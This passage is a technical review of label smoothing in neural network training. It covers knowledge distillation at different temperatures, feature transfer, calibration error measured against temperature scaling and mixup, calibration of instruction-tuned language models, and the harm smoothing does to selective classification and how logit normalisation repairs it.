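| Dataset and student | One-hot teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.43 | 71.82 |
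| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.33 | 77.05 |
| Birds (CUB), ResNet-18 | 77.12 | 78.38 |
| Birds (CUB), ResNet-50 | 80.91 | 82.36 |

On the bird images, the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate, which could explain the better students. The two ImageNet teachers were almost equally accurate (76.06 and 76.13 per cent), so the students there must have benefited from something else. Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing erases information, but argue that what is lost mostly concerns easy distinctions, such as telling a poodle from a tench. Tighter clusters also put more space between toy and miniature poodles, which are hard to tell apart.

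The choice of temperature resolves much of this dispute. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, repeated the comparison at several temperatures:

| Student | Teacher's labels | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | one-hot | 71.55 | 71.35 | 69.57 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | smoothed | 71.62 | 68.43 | 66.57 |
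| ResNet-50, ImageNet | one-hot | 76.50 | 76.20 | 75.39 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | smoothed | 77.04 | 76.10 | 75.82 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | one-hot | 81.14 | 81.90 | 81.26 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | smoothed | 81.73 | 80.61 | 78.96 |

At a temperature of 1, every student does at least as well with the smoothed teacher as with the unsmoothed one. At higher temperatures, small students do much worse with the smoothed teacher. Müller and colleagues trained their MNIST students to match the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature, so those students' poor results fit the pattern. Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend combining a smoothed teacher with a temperature of 1.

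Temperature doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Müller and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the smoothed teachers in that experiment. They used temperatures from 1 to 16 for the one-hot teachers, which gave those teachers the advantage of tuning. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, smoothing makes almost no difference to the two small students and adds half a point for ResNet-50.

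Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that a higher temperature does harm by pulling the student's features for similar classes together. For a standard poodle, it raises the teacher's probability of "miniature poodle", so the features for the two breeds move closer and the extra space between them disappears. They measured ten ImageNet classes and found that raising the temperature from 1 to 3 moved each one closer to similar classes on the training images, relative to its distance from the others. The changes were all below 4 per cent, though, which seems small for a five-point drop in ResNet-18's accuracy.

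The number of classes probably matters too. A teacher that exactly matches smoothed ImageNet labels, with ε = 0.1, gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.09 at a temperature of 2 and to 0.02 at 3, because the 999 small probabilities together outweigh the large one. The loss then mostly measures how well the student copies 999 nearly equal logits. A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would end up with the same logits at any temperature, but a small student can't, and a high temperature gives most weight to the least informative part of the teacher's output. This would explain why ResNet-18 lost 5.1 points between temperatures 1 and 3, while ResNet-50 lost only 1.2.

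The students' poor performance at high temperatures fits the third view, that a target helps by describing how classes resemble one another. The results at a temperature of 1 favour the first two views, because students gained from softer targets that carried less information about each image.

### Transfer to other tasks

Features that keep only what separates the training classes should also be less useful for new classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine losses. They froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of eight other datasets. Separately, they fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the losses, with the average over all eight datasets in the last column.

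| Training loss | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one-hot labels | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Stronger weight penalty on the last layer | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
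| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the features and the class's weights, ignoring their lengths. It was among the best losses on ImageNet, but its frozen features scored 23.6 points lower than those from plain cross-entropy on cars. Label smoothing lowered the score by 5.5 points on cars and 1.9 on food, but raised it by 0.9 on pets. This gain is possibly because ImageNet already has many classes for dog breeds, so label smoothing sharpens distinctions that are useful for the new task.

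Every loss that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more clearly in the last hidden layer. The choice of loss noticeably changed the internal representations only in about the last third of the network, which explains why that choice hardly mattered after fine-tuning.

These results support the second view. Dropout and a stronger weight penalty use ordinary one-hot labels, and they reproduce both label smoothing's gain on ImageNet and its weaker transfer. Guo et al.'s free-feature model predicts something similar, since a weight penalty can produce the same final logits as smoothing. A better description of uncertain labels can't be the common cause, because most of these losses don't change the labels. MaxSup, which compresses classes less than label smoothing, also recovers part of the lost transfer performance.

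The evidence for the fourth view is mixed. Smoothing does change the features in the last layers, which discard detail that the training task doesn't need. But the earlier layers, which detect most of the patterns in an image, look much the same under every loss. Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers, though, so they could have missed a change in a few rare features.

### Measuring calibration

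A network is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|,

where n is the number of predictions and n₁ the number in the first bin.

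Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.60, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the ECE.

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. This network was right 77 times out of 100. If it had given every prediction a confidence of 0.77, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its safe answers from its doubtful ones.

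Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. Temperature scaling changes the network's confidence but never its predicted class.

| Network | ECE, one-hot labels | ECE, one-hot labels and temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
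| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Transformer, English to German | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Smoothing removes at least half of the calibration error in each case, but temperature scaling does slightly better and needs no retraining. Temperature scaling improves calibration without changing which class the network predicts, so better calibration can't be what makes smoothed networks more accurate.

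### When softer targets make a network too cautious

With unlimited data, label smoothing would make calibration worse, because the output that minimises the smoothed loss gives the most likely class a probability ε(η − 1/K) below its true probability η. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a perfectly trained network would be only 91% confident about a picture that is certainly a cat. Smoothing improves calibration in practice because real networks memorise their training images and are then overconfident about new ones. If it lowers confidence by more than this excess, the network becomes underconfident.

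Smoothing with ε = 0.05 lowers the target only from 1 to about 0.95, but it could remove almost all of an error of 0.150 on CIFAR-100, probably because it reduces the logit gap. For 100 classes and ε = 0.05, the best gap is about 7.6. If a new image reaches only half the gap of the training images, its top class gets a probability of 0.31. If training on one-hot labels had pushed the gap to 20, half of it would still give a probability above 0.99. In the pictures of Müller and colleagues, the tight training clusters did spread towards the centre on new images, and this spread produced the full range of confidence. This is good evidence for the finite target of the first view, although any penalty that keeps the logits small should have a similar effect.

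Mixup also lowers confidence, but the findings on calibration conflict. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that mixup improves calibration and names one-hot labels as a likely cause of overconfidence. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixup can worsen calibration and proposes an extra loss term to correct it.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing networks before temperature scaling. Any method that lowers confidence looks good against an overconfident baseline, but temperature scaling gives the baseline the same benefit. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) notes that temperature scaling can change the ranking of methods and cites a finding that mixup's calibration can then be worse. It proposes mixing similar examples more strongly than dissimilar ones.

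Mixup networks can also be underconfident because they are trained on mixed images but tested on ordinary ones, a mismatch that Carratino and colleagues corrected. Comparisons are therefore fairer when each method has its own temperature, and mixup then has no reliable advantage.

### Fine-tuned language models

A new use of smoothing is in instruction tuning, which trains a language model further on examples of requests and good answers and tends to make it overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned three small open models on three datasets, with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1, and tested each on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. After tuning on one dataset, the ECE of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a collection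 of exam questions, was 0.050 without smoothing and 0.012 with it, and that of Gemma 2 2B was 0.341 without smoothing and 0.020 with it.

The overall pattern is convincing, but on one test the results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B are identical to three decimal places in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. The comparison also omits temperature scaling, which did as well as smoothing in the older experiments.

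A follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, used the same kind of questions in two tests, one covering 29 languages and the other 42. Tuning raised confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data, such as Yoruba, with little or no gain in accuracy. Smoothing lowered the average ECE in all 12 comparisons. On the 42-language test, tuning had raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, and smoothing brought it down to 0.044. The gains were smaller on the harder 29-language test, where Llama 3.1 8B's ECE only fell from 0.159 to 0.153 on one dataset.

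The finite target doesn't directly explain these improvements. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, each wrong token gets a target of 0.0000004. The multilingual tests compare only the probabilities of the listed answers, so with four answers, a model that matched the smoothed target exactly would give the correct one a probability above 0.99999. The models must have stopped far short of that target, with much of the remaining probability on plausible alternatives. This fits the second view better, because a penalty restrains the logits throughout training, however far the model is from an exact fit.

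### Large vocabularies and small hidden layers

Smoothing helped some language models much less than others. Among Llama 3 models, the benefit was clear at 8 billion weights, smaller at 3 billion and smaller still at 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be.

The last layer turns a hidden vector of D numbers into one logit for each of V tokens. If every entry of the hidden vector has size at most σ_h, and the layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most σ_C, the logit vector has a length of at most

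σ_C × σ_h × √D.

For a given length, the most confident output has one high logit and V − 1 equal low ones. The largest possible gap g between them is then almost exactly the same expression, and the top token's probability is at most

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)).

A gap of 12 allows a top probability of 0.84 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 0.39 with 256,000. Doubling D multiplies the gap by √2, to about 17, which raises the top probability with 256,000 tokens to 0.99. A model with a large vocabulary and a small hidden layer may therefore be unable to become overconfident. Smoothing can only lower confidence, so it would not help such a model and could make it worse if it is already underconfident.

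The mathematics is right, but it may not explain the experiments. The limit depends on the sizes of the weights and hidden values, which can differ from model to model. It also applies to confidence over the whole vocabulary, whereas in a choice between four answers, a gap of 12 still allows near certainty, however large the vocabulary is.

Gemma 2 2B is the clearest exception. It has a vocabulary of about 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was by far the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to logit capping, which keeps the logits within a fixed range and, they say, lets smaller models become overconfident. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own theorem, in which smaller logits make predictions less concentrated.

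They also suggest that smoothing preserves calibration by making a model's features more diverse. But in image classifiers, smoothing makes the features within a class less diverse, so this explanation would need to be checked by measuring feature diversity directly.

Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because the loss involves every logit. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, smoothing doubled the memory that a standard compiled program needed for the loss, from 8,000 to 16,000 megabytes. A program by Huang, Lu and Zeng needs about 1,160 megabytes with or without smoothing.

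### Rejecting doubtful cases

In selective classification, a system accepts a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold, and may pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. The trade-off between the two depends only on how the confidences rank the predictions, so good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective classification.

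Xia and colleagues plotted risk against coverage for networks that differed only in smoothing strength. They trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They left out mixup and CutMix because these also change the labels. Smoothing could slightly lower the risk when every prediction was accepted. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary one, and stronger smoothing did more harm. To keep errors to at most 1 per cent of accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed networks had to reject almost everything. In one street scene, both networks misclassified part of the pavement as road. The ordinary network gave that region low confidence, but the smoothed one ranked it among its most confident predictions.

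The harm was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues added about 51,000 sketches of ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary test photographs and accepted the 9,088 predictions (a tenth of the total) with the highest confidence. The table shows ResNet-50's errors among them.

| Smoothing strength ε | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8 |
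| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0 |

The vision transformer showed the same trend less strongly, with its error rate rising from 1.4 to 6.0 per cent.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that rejecting a plain network's least confident predictions was highly competitive with many specialised methods on ImageNet. Label smoothing therefore damages a simple method that more elaborate ones struggle to improve on.

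### Why the order changes

A network that fitted the smoothed labels exactly would still rank inputs in the same order by confidence, because its confidence would rise with the true probability. The damage to the ranking must therefore come from inputs that the network fits badly.

Xia and colleagues trace it to the gradient. If ηₖ is the true probability of class k, the average gradient for its logit is pₖ − ηₖ with ordinary labels and pₖ − (1 − ε)ηₖ − ε/K with smoothed ones. The difference,

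ε(ηₖ − 1/K),

is the extra downward push from smoothing. For the predicted class, ηₖ is the probability that the prediction is right, so smoothing pushes the top logit down more when the network is more likely to be right.

Label smoothing lowers confidence in correct predictions relative to mistakes, because it pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right. For example, with ten classes and ε = 0.1, a network might be equally confident about two images, though its prediction is right with probability 0.95 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The extra downward push is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.085 on the first and only 0.02 on the second. If the prediction is certainly wrong, the push is −0.01, so smoothing raises the top logit slightly.

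The argument is about gradients during training, but rejection happens on new images, so the argument needs evidence from new images too. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions that had the same top probability on their test photographs. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, the top logit was higher for the wrong predictions, while in the ordinary network it was about the same for both.

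The first view alone predicts no harm to the order. The second view explains the harm better, because the penalty ε(z_y − z̄) acts on the logit of the annotated class and barely affects a high logit for a wrong class. If that is the cause, MaxSup should do less harm, since it always penalises the highest logit.

### Repairing the order

The repair is simple and needs no retraining. Logit normalisation centres the logits at zero and divides them by a measure of their overall size,

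(|z₁|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p),

with p chosen on held-out data. The highest normalised logit then replaces the highest probability as the measure of confidence.

Suppose the two largest logits are 8 and 6 for one image and 5 and 3 for another, and the rest are close to zero. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the top probabilities are similar, about 0.88 for the first image and slightly lower for the second. Dividing by the norm with p = 2 gives top logits of 8/10 = 0.80 and 5/√34 = 0.86, so the image with the larger logits now ranks lower. This is the right correction for a smoothed network, where larger logits at the same probability are a sign of a mistake. Normalising the logits brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones. It did little for the ordinary networks, where the size of the top logit is no such sign. Much of the information about which predictions are doubtful evidently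 remains in the sizes of the logits after smoothing.

Smoothing can help a network reject images from classes it never saw in training, a problem called open-set recognition. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes label smoothing as one of the main reasons for recent progress on this problem. Smoothing produces compact, well-separated clusters, which leave more empty space where unknown classes can stand out. The paper's method applies more smoothing to examples that are well separated from competing classes and less to those close to another class. This generally improved results further, by up to 4.7 per cent.

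The contrast with Xia and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Bahavan and colleagues use smoothing only to shape the features, then freeze them and train the final classifier on one-hot labels. Smoothing's uneven push on the top logit therefore does not act on the layer that produces the confidence.
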